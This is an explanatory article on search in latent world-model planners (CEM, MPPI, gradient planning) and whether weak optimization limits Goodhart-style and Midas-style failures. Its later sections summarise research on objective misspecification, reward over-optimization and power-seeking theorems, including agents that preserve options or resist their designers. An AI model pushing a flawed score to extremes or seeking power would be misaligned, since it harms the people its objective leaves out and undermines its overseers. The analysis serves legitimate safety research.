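# How strongly planners in latent world models optimize, and whether weak search is a safety margin

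## What a latent planner is

A latent planner is a program that uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores each predicted outcome, and acts on the best-scoring sequence it has found. Researchers mostly build these planners to control simulated or real robots, and the score usually measures how closely the predicted scene matches a picture of the goal.

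A working planner tries a limited number of action sequences and then stops, so it may not find the best-scoring plan. People often reason as though it does, and some well-known arguments about dangerous AI start from that assumption. The open questions are how close the planner comes to the best plan available and, if it falls well short, whether that makes anyone safer.

### The model and the planning problem

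A latent world model has two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, usually a camera image, into a list of numbers called the latent state. The predictor takes a latent state and an action and estimates the next latent state. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact example. Its encoder reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to 192 numbers, and the whole model has 15 million parameters.

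Such a model learns from recordings of images and actions, with no reward or stated task. At each recorded step, the training procedure compares the predicted next state with the encoding of the actual next image and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. An encoder that gives every image the same code would make prediction trivial, so Maes and colleagues add a second training term that keeps the codes spread out. Other groups use a pretrained encoder and keep its weights fixed.

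To look more than one step ahead, the planner feeds the predictor's output back into the predictor, together with the next action. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. Errors accumulate along a rollout, so a longer horizon lets the planner see further ahead but less accurately.

Write $o_0$ for the current observation, $o_g$ for the goal image and $a_1, \dots, a_H$ for a candidate sequence of actions over a horizon of $H$ steps. The rollout is then

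$$\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \qquad \hat z_t = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_{t-1}, a_t) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, H,$$

the encoded goal, or goal embedding, is $z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$, and the planning problem is

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \; \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

The planner searches for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to the encoded goal. The squared distance between the two is the planning cost.

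Designers vary this cost. Some add a smaller term for the robot's own position, which it can read from its joints. Others sum absolute differences instead of squared ones. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) adds up the distance to the goal at every predicted step, which beat the final-state cost by 8% on a two-room navigation task. The "best" plan is therefore best only under the cost a designer chose.

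The formula defines a best plan but gives no way to find it. A single plan for Push-T, a common test task, has 50 unknowns, because it covers five model steps with five small actions each, and each action has two coordinates (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*). A planner can compute a candidate's cost only by running the predictor on it. The three usual search methods (the cross-entropy method, model predictive path integral control or MPPI, and gradient descent on the actions) all start with a rough guess and improve it for a set number of rounds. Maes and colleagues, who use the cross-entropy method, note that it is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

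### Origins, systems and test tasks

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea of a world model to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which presented it as a distillation of work going back to 1990. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had an encoder and a predictor but did not search, meaning it never rolled out alternative futures to compare them. In a car-racing game, a linear controller with 867 parameters mapped the current latent state and the predictor's memory directly to steering, acceleration and braking. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game.

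PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2019, searched in latent space for action sequences with high predicted reward. Its model also learned to reconstruct images and predict rewards. In a 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun put planning with a learned model at the core of an autonomous agent. As *VJEPA* (2026) summarizes it, he proposed making predictions at several levels and timescales without reconstructing observations or explicitly modeling reward. The underlying design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which the network predicts the code of the next observation rather than its pixels.

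Five systems in this line recur in the evidence on planning:

- DINO-WM, from Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, joins a trained predictor to DINOv2, an existing image encoder with fixed weights.
- V-JEPA 2-AC, the planning model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), puts a predictor of about 300 million parameters on a large video encoder and controls real robot arms.
- JEPA-WMs is the name Terver and colleagues give to the whole family of such models, and also the usual name for the set of trained models they released.
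- LeWorldModel, or LeWM, learns its encoder and predictor together from raw images on a single graphics card.
- H-JEPA, from Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, stacks several world models so that the upper ones look further ahead and set subgoals for the lower ones. (LeCun had used the same label for his hierarchical proposal.)

Researchers compare these systems on small tasks, most of them simulated. In Push-T, a round pusher must push a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a given position and angle, and must also end up in the right place itself. Wall and TwoRoom are nearly the same task. In both, a dot must get from one room to another through the only door in the wall between them, which may mean moving away from the goal first. PointMaze is similar, but uses a maze and a ball that has inertia. In Cube, a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and sets it down at a target.

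For tasks such as Push-T and Cube, experimenters usually take the start and the goal from the same recording, with the goal 25 simulator steps after the start. This guarantees that the goal is reachable, and the recorded actions provide a known solution to compare with the planner's. But a 25-step plan in a two-dimensional game is much smaller in scale than the plans that worry people, so results from these tasks are more informative about how the search methods behave than about any system of consequence.

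### One decision of a robot

V-JEPA 2-AC runs the whole loop on a real robot, a table-top arm with a two-finger gripper, filmed by one uncalibrated camera. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper closed around a cup.

The encoder converts the current camera frame and the goal photograph into two grids of vectors. The planner then draws 800 candidate actions at random. Each consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation, and one for the gripper. The planner limits each move to about 13 cm, because larger moves are unusual in the training recordings. For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent state that should result, and the planner measures its distance from the encoded goal. The planner keeps the best candidates and draws 800 new ones around them, for ten rounds in total. This requires 8,000 predictions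 and takes 16 seconds on one graphics card. The arm carries out the selected action, the camera takes a new frame, and the process repeats.

In this setup the planner searched only one step ahead. Picking up an object and putting it elsewhere requires planning further ahead, so people supplied two intermediate goal photographs and a fixed schedule for switching between them. With this help, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box, over ten trials per object in each of two laboratories.

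Replanning means executing part or all of a plan, observing the result and planning again. It is also called model predictive control or receding-horizon control. V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every action, while LeWM executes all five model steps of a plan, or 25 simulator steps, before replanning.

Replanning can greatly improve a planner's measured performance. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DINO-WM solved 74% of Wall tasks and 80% of PointMaze tasks when it planned once and executed the result without further observations. With replanning, it solved 96% and 98%. On Push-T the gain was smaller, from 86% to 90%. Each new observation resets the rollout to the true state, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over and the planner can improve on a merely adequate plan. In one V-JEPA 2-AC reaching test, the correct move was 0.1 units along one axis, but the lowest predicted cost was at a move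 of about 0.05. A planner that stopped there would cover only about half the distance, but the move works as a first step because it goes in the right direction and the next frame shows how far is left.

### Predicted cost, true cost and what people want

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The planner minimizes the predicted cost, which is the distance between the predicted final state and the encoded goal. The true cost is the same distance for the state the plan actually reaches, measured by executing the plan, taking a picture of the result, and encoding it. The third is what the people who set the task want, which need not be a distance between encodings.

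Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the relation between the first two as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

where $c(a)$ is the predicted cost of an action sequence $a$, $c_{\text{real}}(a)$ its true cost and $\epsilon(a)$ the contribution of mistaken prediction. The true cost minus the predicted cost, or $-\epsilon(a)$, is the plan's optimism. It is large when the model overrates the plan. While it searches, the planner has access only to $c(a)$, and so cannot tell a good plan from an overrated one with the same score.

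Experiments use a pass-or-fail test as a proxy for what people want, and this proxy can also be inaccurate. Yin and colleagues looked at 34 Push-T episodes that a JEPA-WMs planner had failed. In 18 of them, the block was within the permitted distance and angle of its goal and only the pusher was out of place, so someone who only wanted the block moved would have been satisfied with the result.

A prediction error is a mistake in what the world model says an action will do. Jia and colleagues give an example from Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the arm has to open a door. The model predicted that the planner's chosen action would open the door, and gave that action a lower cost than a solution known to work. When the arm carried out the action, the door was left half open. Across the Metaworld tasks, the cost was reliable when the researchers computed it on the scenes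 the simulator actually reached, with a randomly chosen success scoring better than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. When they computed it on the model's predictions of those same scenes, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

An objective error is a mismatch between what the cost rewards and what the designers want, and it would remain even if every prediction were perfect. Zhang and colleagues describe one in a maze task where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a location. The goal is an image of the robot at that location with its legs in a particular pose. A detailed latent state records both leg pose and location, so the cost penalizes the wrong pose as well as the wrong place. The single-level planner succeeded 18% of the time. Measuring distance in a more abstract latent space, which keeps the robot's position but loses most of the leg pose,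 raised success to between 21% and 31%, depending on the model. The full three-level planner, which also splits the route into subgoals, reached 73%. The mismatched cost therefore explains some of the failures in that maze, but probably not most of them.

More or better training data can reduce a prediction error but not an objective error. Terver and colleagues found that even models that could accurately predict long action sequences did not necessarily plan well.

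Searching harder does not remove either error, because it can only lower the predicted cost. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that on the Wall task, the executed plans got worse past a certain point while the predicted cost kept falling. A harder search can fix a third kind of failure, in which the predictions are accurate and the cost is the right one, but the planner never tried the action sequence that would have worked.

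## What arguments about extreme outcomes assume about maximization

The half-open door in Metaworld was a small failure. According to an older argument, the same mechanism, a search that pushes a flawed score as far as it will go, would do serious damage in a much more capable system. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Russell argued that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables in its world, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

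Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The objective omits or mismeasures something that people value.
2. The system selects the plan that scores highest on that objective.
3. The highest-scoring plans lie where the objective and people's wishes diverge.
4. So the outcome is bad.

Premise 2 is literally false of any working latent planner. How much that matters depends on whether the argument still works if we replace "highest" with "close to the highest", or only "higher than most".

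### How much maximization each premise requires

Premise 1 doesn't require any maximization, because it concerns the objective and would be true even of a system that never searched. For example, the cost function in Zhang and colleagues' maze penalizes the wrong leg pose however many plans the planner tries.

The argument often works with much weaker optimization than the exact maximum mentioned in premise 2. The essay *Goodhart's Curse*, named after Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth 10 dollars each, and the system's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2 dollars. The other five are worth minus 20 dollars each, with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. With these numbers, a system that picks the highest estimate chooses one of the bad five about 90% of the time and loses 17 dollars on average, while picking at random loses 5 dollars on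 average. The essay adds that the problem grows with the number of options, and that gradient ascent has it too, because following the slope of an estimate also means following its errors.

Distance from the maximum could matter for premise 3, which describes the top of the ranking and may not hold further down. Russell wrote "often", and the post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines when the claim holds. It is likely to hold if the objective pushes its own variables to values that would not occur naturally, and much less clear if ordinary values are enough. A planner with a goal image is closer to the second case, because an ordinary scene, such as a T-shaped block in a certain place, brings its cost to zero. However, nothing in the basic cost keeps the planner's action sequences similar to the ones in the recordings.

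The conclusion also covers two different outcomes. If the objective is wrong, the planner produces something people did not want, and a more capable planner produces more of it. With a prediction error, the robot usually just accomplishes little. A failed plan can still cause damage, but the search was not selecting for that damage. The Midas story is about objective errors, so evidence that a world model's errors lead its planner to choose bad plans supports the classical argument only indirectly.

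### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, two of which matter most for a search inside a fixed model.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score is true value plus error, so that choosing a high score selects partly for high value and partly for high error. In an auction, for example, the winner has probably overestimated the item's value, even if every bidder's estimate is right on average. The effect appears even when selection is as mild as choosing the higher-scoring of two options.

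Extremal Goodhart occurs when the score tracks value among ordinary options but not among unusual ones. V-JEPA 2-AC guards against this by limiting the size of each move. The risk depends on which actions a search samples as well as how strongly it optimizes. Even a large search can avoid the problem if its proposal distribution is confined to familiar actions, but with a very wide distribution, the first random draw can already be an unfamiliar action.

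### The best of 9,000 draws

A small calculation shows how far selection gets without finding any maximum. Write the score of a plan as

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is its true value and $X$ the error. For a planner, $V$ is minus the true cost and $U$ is minus the predicted cost, which makes $X$ the plan's optimism. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Draw 9,000 plans at random, slightly more than the 8,000 predictions V-JEPA 2-AC makes for one decision, and keep the one with the highest score.

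The largest of 9,000 normal draws is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the winning score averages about 5.4. Value and error contribute equally, so the winner's expected true value is half of that, about 2.7. A planner that ranked plans by true value would get 3.8. The flawed score overstates the chosen plan's value by a factor of two, but choosing by it still achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

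High scores tend to come from both value and error, because normal distributions make extremes of either one rare. A score of 5.4 made up of two moderate parts is roughly 1,500 times as likely as one that combines average value with an error of 5.4.

That changes when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Take an error with the density

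$$f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi (1 + x^2)^2}.$$

The error distribution has the same mean and standard deviation as before, but the chance of an error above $x$ falls only in proportion to $1/x^3$. Errors above 5 occur about once in 600 draws, compared with once in 3.5 million for the normal distribution. The winning score rises to about 17 on average, nearly all of it error, and the winner's expected true value drops to about 0.3.

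| Number of draws | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 9,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 9 million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

With normal error, more search always improves the chosen plan on average, but by less and less. With the heavy-tailed error, a planner does best by stopping after a few dozen draws. By 9 million draws, the chosen plan is almost no better than a random one, though it is not worse. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that selecting on a score with independent error never lowers the expected true value below the average of all options.

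### Useful, useless or harmful selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens in the limit for several kinds of error, all independent of the goal:

- If the goal and the error are both normal, the expected goal keeps rising as selection tightens. The correlation between score and goal among the selected options does fall to zero, but extremely slowly.
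- If the goal lies evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, selection becomes useless beyond a certain point. With an error whose standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the point comes at about the top 1.4% of options, and by then the expected goal has already reached 0.99.
- If the goal is the same but the error follows a power law, selection becomes harmful. The expected goal rises, then falls, and ends up back at its unselected average.
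- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. The score becomes an excellent guide when the goal has the heavier tail. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top options.

"Harmful" here means worse than milder selection, as in the right-hand column of the table. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved more general versions of the two extremes. When the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true value falls back to the average. When the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit.

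The point at which stronger selection becomes harmful varies enormously. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that for a bounded goal with power-law error, selecting by a score that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal can become counterproductive when the selection is stricter than the top 14%. For a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is the top 49%. But in one of their examples with two power laws, the correlation turned negative only at a selectivity of around one in four million. A search of 9,000 draws would be far past the turning point for the bounded goal, but far short of it in the example with two power laws.

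They also simulated a content recommender, using a measure that underestimated how strongly past content would shape users' stated preferences. They tried 100,000 random settings of the algorithm and took the one with the best measured score. Across the settings, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Even this crude search was enough to select a setting that scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the true goal. The best setting for the true goal scored 56,539 on it.

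All the theorems above rely on independence, and real errors may well depend on how good an option is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. For a normal goal with variance $a$, a normal error with variance $b$ and a covariance of $c$ between them, they found that the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold $m$ approaches

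$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c} \, m .$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the fraction is one half, as in the best-of-9,000 example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction always positive. They call the result benign because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the score disappears. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative. For example, it is minus one quarter when $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, because the score overrates the worst options most. Harder selection then makes the outcome steadily worse, even without a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a heavy-tailed case with dependent error in which the expected goal falls without limit.

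Light-tailed error is reassuring only if the error is reasonably independent of value. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. The researchers took this as a sign that the error was light-tailed, but thought it was probably not independent of the texts' quality.

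The limits don't apply literally to a latent planner whose cost is a squared distance. Such a cost cannot go below zero, so the planner can underestimate a plan's cost by no more than the plan's true cost. It still matters whether sound plans outnumber overrated ones among those with a predicted cost near zero. Jia and colleagues' Metaworld result is not encouraging, because the cost of predicted scenes barely separated successes from failures. But that result describes plans in general, while the planner chooses from the top of the ranking.

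### When the objective leaves something out

The calculations so far treat error as random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models Russell's case, in which designers leave some of the attributes of the world that people care about out of a robot's objective. People's utility strictly increases with every attribute, but increasing any attribute also uses more of a shared resource. Once the resource runs out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

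Their first theorem says that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could still raise its score by lowering an unmentioned attribute to increase a mentioned one. The second theorem gives conditions under which people's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough.

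Both theorems assume complete optimization: given enough time, the robot gets as close as one likes to the best possible score. An example shows how much can hang on this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is their sum, and the objective mentions only the first two. Suppose that those two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and that nothing can go below 0. As the robot shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the numbers run as follows:

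| Mentioned attributes (each) | Unmentioned attributes (each) | Robot's score | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

People would be best off if the robot stopped at 71% of the maximum score. If it stopped 1% short of the maximum, they would be back where they started, and only beyond that point would they end up worse off. In this example, getting close to the maximum is not enough to produce the bad outcome, although a different resource limit would change the point at which net harm begins.

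Stopping early isn't enough to prevent harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can do harm from the start if it is wasteful, meaning that it destroys a great deal of something its objective doesn't mention for a tiny gain in its score. Their guarantee of improvement holds only if the changes are small, the robot wastes nothing, and the objective lists the attributes that currently offer people the most for the resources they use. Weak search doesn't ensure these conditions, and a planner that keeps the best of a few thousand candidate plans may well keep a wasteful one.

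A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that the model rules out efficiency gains. Someone sleeping on the floor for no reason can move to the bed and be better off in every respect. In the model, however, every improvement seems to come at the expense of something else. The objection is partly right, but the model allows for unused resources at the start, which a robot could use up before taking anything away. Complete optimization eventually exhausts them, so the objection is more about when the harm begins than whether it happens.

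### Power-seeking without optimality

Another argument doesn't assume any particular flaw in the objective. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many simple environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent alive and its options open. Those theorems were about exactly optimal policies, so they seemed to have little bearing on real systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's dissertation, acknowledges that real agents will not be perfectly optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the optimality requirement.

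One illustration is a Pac-Man game with three final outcomes. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it, and if it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so an optimal player goes right in the other four.

Turner and Tadepalli require retargetability instead of optimality. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed reshuffling of its settings, such as swapping the utilities of death and the cherry, always turns a preference for the first set into a preference for the second. If $n$ such reshufflings lead to distinct settings, at least $n$ times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first.

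Many weak choosers meet the condition. Suppose an agent draws two of the three outcomes at random, with replacement, and takes the better one. It dies with probability 5/9 if death has the highest utility, 1/3 if death is in the middle, and 1/9 if death is lowest, so it favors survival in the same four orders as the optimal player. The theorem also covers agents that accept anything above a threshold, agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, and quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction.

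This breadth makes the result less alarming than its title suggests. The theorem also covers an agent that picks outcomes at random, which survives two times out of three because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The theorem counts options, and "most settings" means most rearrangements of a utility function. Designers do not choose objectives by shuffling utilities, so a tendency across all rearrangements may be weak evidence about the objectives people actually use. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) notes that some researchers dispute that capable systems would inevitably converge on goals such as self-preservation. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI, and that retargetability over single actions is less worrying than over final outcomes.

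Discussions of extreme outcomes also raise doubts about whether training on a reward produces a system that pursues the reward. This doubt has little force for a latent planner, because it explicitly minimizes a cost. If the goal image changes, the same program plans toward a different outcome, so it is highly retargetable among the outcomes it can reach.

In Turner and Tadepalli's argument, an agent's weakness matters because it limits which outcomes the agent can reach. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, whatever the reward, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to anything outside. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can be retargeted to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli explain the present lack of danger in the same way, saying that current agents cannot learn the long action sequences needed to resist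 their designers. On this view, an agent that falls far short of the optimum is still a concern if it can reach the relevant outcomes.

### Where a planner's weakness could matter

A weak planner can affect premise 2 by reducing selection, and premise 3 by keeping the search away from plans where score and wishes diverge. Less selection helps when the search would otherwise pass a turning point, as with heavy-tailed error or the recommender's last 1%. Without a turning point, less selection just produces worse plans.

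Using this deliberately would require knowing where the turning point is, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate it in advance. They are writing about training, where limited computing power always leaves a system short of its objective. They call for an explicit limit on optimization instead of relying on this shortfall, which they see as one more way for the system to differ from what its developers intended.

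Whether a weak search misses the divergent plans depends largely on how rare they are. If one plan in a billion exploits a flaw, 9,000 random draws have about a 1 in 110,000 chance of including one, so a weak search offers protection. If the rate is one in a thousand, the draws will almost certainly include several, and half as many draws would still very likely include at least one. These figures assume independent draws. A planner that uses early results to choose later rollouts can find rare plans with far fewer rollouts.

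## How the cross-entropy method, MPPI and gradient planning search

The cross-entropy method, MPPI and gradient descent all use the plans they have already tried to choose which to try next. This makes them much better than random sampling at improving an ordinary plan, but it can make them worse at finding a rare one, because a search that has moved toward one group of plans no longer tries plans outside that group.

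### A problem with two valleys

A plan with a single unknown number $x$ is enough to show the difference. Suppose its predicted cost is

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} |x - 3| & \text{if } |x - 3| \le 0.005, \\ 1 + x^2/2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The wide valley has its lowest point at $x = 0$, where the cost is 1. A slit 0.01 wide at $x = 3$ has a cost of 0. The best plan is therefore $x = 3$, but the cost rises steadily from $x = 0$ to the edge of the slit, so a planner can't detect the slit from the costs outside it.

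If the planner starts with a standard normal proposal distribution, one draw lands in the slit with a probability of about 0.000044. The chance of at least one hit is about 1.3% with 300 draws and about 33% with 9,000 independent draws. These draw counts match the search budget Terver and colleagues used on three of their tasks, which was 300 candidates per round for 30 rounds.

### The cross-entropy method

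Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method (CEM) to estimate the probabilities of rare events in simulations. When used for planning, it treats a good plan as a rare event and keeps adjusting the proposal to make such plans more common:

1. Start with a Gaussian proposal that has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate of every action.
2. Draw $N$ action sequences from it.
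3. Run the predictor on each sequence and compute its cost.
4. Keep the $K$ cheapest sequences, known as the elites, and refit the Gaussian to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then execute the first actions of the final mean.

If $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(K)}$ are the elites, the refitting step is

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} a^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(a^{(k)} - \mu\right)^2,$$

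separately for each coordinate. Only the ranking of the costs matters, so an elite that is far better than the others counts no more than they do. And because each coordinate has its own standard deviation, the proposal cannot express that two actions should change together.

Terver and colleagues start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keep 10 elites out of 300 samples. They chose their settings by a careful grid search and report that success is very sensitive to them, even with the same world model.

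In the two-valley problem, the first round misses the slit 98.7% of the time. When it does, the elites are the ten draws closest to 0, all within about 0.04 of it, and the refitted standard deviation is about 0.024. The slit is now more than 120 standard deviations away, so the other 8,700 rollouts have practically no chance of reaching it. The planner's chance of ever trying a plan in the slit is therefore 1.3%, not 33%.

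Even if one draw hits the slit, the search usually doesn't settle there. With one elite at 3 and nine near 0, the new mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.95. There is only about a 2% chance that any of the next 300 draws hits the slit again, and if none does, the search closes in on 0. A program could save the best plan it has seen, but the version that Terver and colleagues describe returns the final mean.

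*Bregman Centroid Guided Cross-Entropy Method* (2025) describes early variance collapse as a common weakness of plain CEM. As the elites concentrate, the search often collapses into a local optimum. One remedy is to split the sampling budget among several smaller searches run in parallel. *A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method* (2022) did this and found the global optimum of a one-dimensional test function more consistently than a single search did, though its convergence proof guarantees only a local optimum.

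More samples per round don't necessarily prevent the collapse either. If the planner always keeps the best thirtieth of its draws, the slit supplies only 0.13% of the elites even with unlimited draws. The standard deviation falls to about 0.11 after one round, and the slit is again out of reach. Keeping exactly ten elites while drawing more plans would eventually work, but the planner would need about 226,000 draws in a round for the expected number landing in the slit to reach ten.

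The theory of CEM is consistent with this. In *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees*, Joseph and Bhatnagar (2018) say that whether the standard method reaches the optimum depends on the objective and on the fraction of samples it keeps. They proved global convergence for a modified version and a particular class of functions. *Cross-Entropy method* uses counterexamples to show that two common assumptions in convergence proofs are necessary. The objective must always give the same candidate the same score, and the proposal must be able to concentrate on the optimum. A latent planner with a deterministic predictor and a Gaussian proposal satisfies both assumptions, but they are not sufficient, because CEM fails on the two-valley problem, which also satisfies them.

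A stronger result holds for problems in which every unknown is either 0 or 1. *Online variants of the cross-entropy method* (2008) builds on a theorem by Costa, Jones and Kroese, who proved that CEM eventually settles on a single string of zeros and ones, though not necessarily the best one. The chance of sampling the best string approaches 1 only if each update moves the proposal a small enough part of the way toward the elites. A better chance of finding the optimum therefore takes more rounds, and a planner with a fixed budget can run few extra ones.

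### MPPI and its temperature

MPPI comes from research on autonomous driving. It also draws candidate plans from a Gaussian, but instead of keeping an elite group, it averages all the candidates and gives cheaper ones more weight. For samples $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(N)}$, one round computes

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(-c(a^{(i)})/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-c(a^{(j)})/\lambda\right)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, a^{(i)}.$$

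The planner then draws new samples around the new mean. Plain MPPI leaves the spread of the proposal unchanged.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how large a difference in cost must be to change the weights much. At a temperature of 1, three plans with costs of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 get 40%, 36% and 24% of the weight, so the result is close to a plain average. At a temperature of 0.1, they get 73%, 27% and 0.5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the lowest-cost plan gets all the weight.

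MPPI can work well in a latent planner. In their EB-JEPA library, Terver and colleagues used it to solve 97% of TwoRoom tasks.

With an unlimited number of samples, the first MPPI update in the two-valley problem gives:

| Temperature | New plan | Predicted cost of the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.0 |

At a temperature of 1, the slit is too narrow to get much weight. At 0.05, it gets most of the weight because its lower cost makes up for its tiny width. At 0.1, both valleys get substantial weight, and their average is a plan that lies in neither and has a higher cost than the bottom of either. Similarly, a robot facing an obstacle may have good plans for steering left and for steering right, but the average of the two goes straight ahead. CEM also averages across separate solutions when its elites fall into two groups.

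Unlike CEM's proposal, MPPI's does not shrink, so with 300 samples per round, every round has a new 1.3% chance of hitting the slit, or about 33% over 30 rounds. At a temperature of 0.05, a single hit takes nearly all the weight and moves the mean to 3. But the proposal is still 200 times as wide as the slit's half-width, so about 30% of rounds centered on 3 draw no plan inside the slit, and the mean then falls back toward 0. After 30 rounds, the planner ends up in the slit only about 4% of the time, unless the program saves the best plan sampled so far.

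### What is proved about MPPI

Most of the convergence results describe an ideal version of MPPI with unlimited samples. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang, 2026) showed that each ideal update is a gradient step on a smoothed version of the cost. If the curvature of the smoothed cost is bounded in a suitable sense, the updates keep lowering that cost and approach a point where its gradient is zero, which need not be the global minimum.

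How much the smoothing helps depends on the proposal's width. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, tested a cost with two equally curved valleys, a deeper one at 0 and a shallower one at 3. When the search started from 4 with a proposal standard deviation of 0.35, it got stuck near 3 at all three temperatures they tried. A standard deviation of 1 smoothed the shallower valley away, and the search moved toward 0.

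They also proved that ideal MPPI can get as close as desired to the global minimum from anywhere in a bounded region if the temperature is low enough for that region. The cost may have many valleys and sharp edges, but it must have a single best plan, and every plan far from it must be worse by a definite margin. The two-valley cost meets these conditions, which is why MPPI finds the slit at the lowest temperature in the table. For smooth costs, *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025) shows that the distance from the optimal actions shrinks with the square of a scale parameter.

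The guarantees for a finite number of samples are much weaker. In Fiedler and Borghi's bound, the number of samples that guarantees an error below $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of unknowns in the plan. For a Push-T plan with 50 unknowns, halving the permitted error multiplies that number by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, because the bound covers difficult cost functions as well as easy ones, but the bound gives no reason to expect that a few thousand rollouts will find the best plan.

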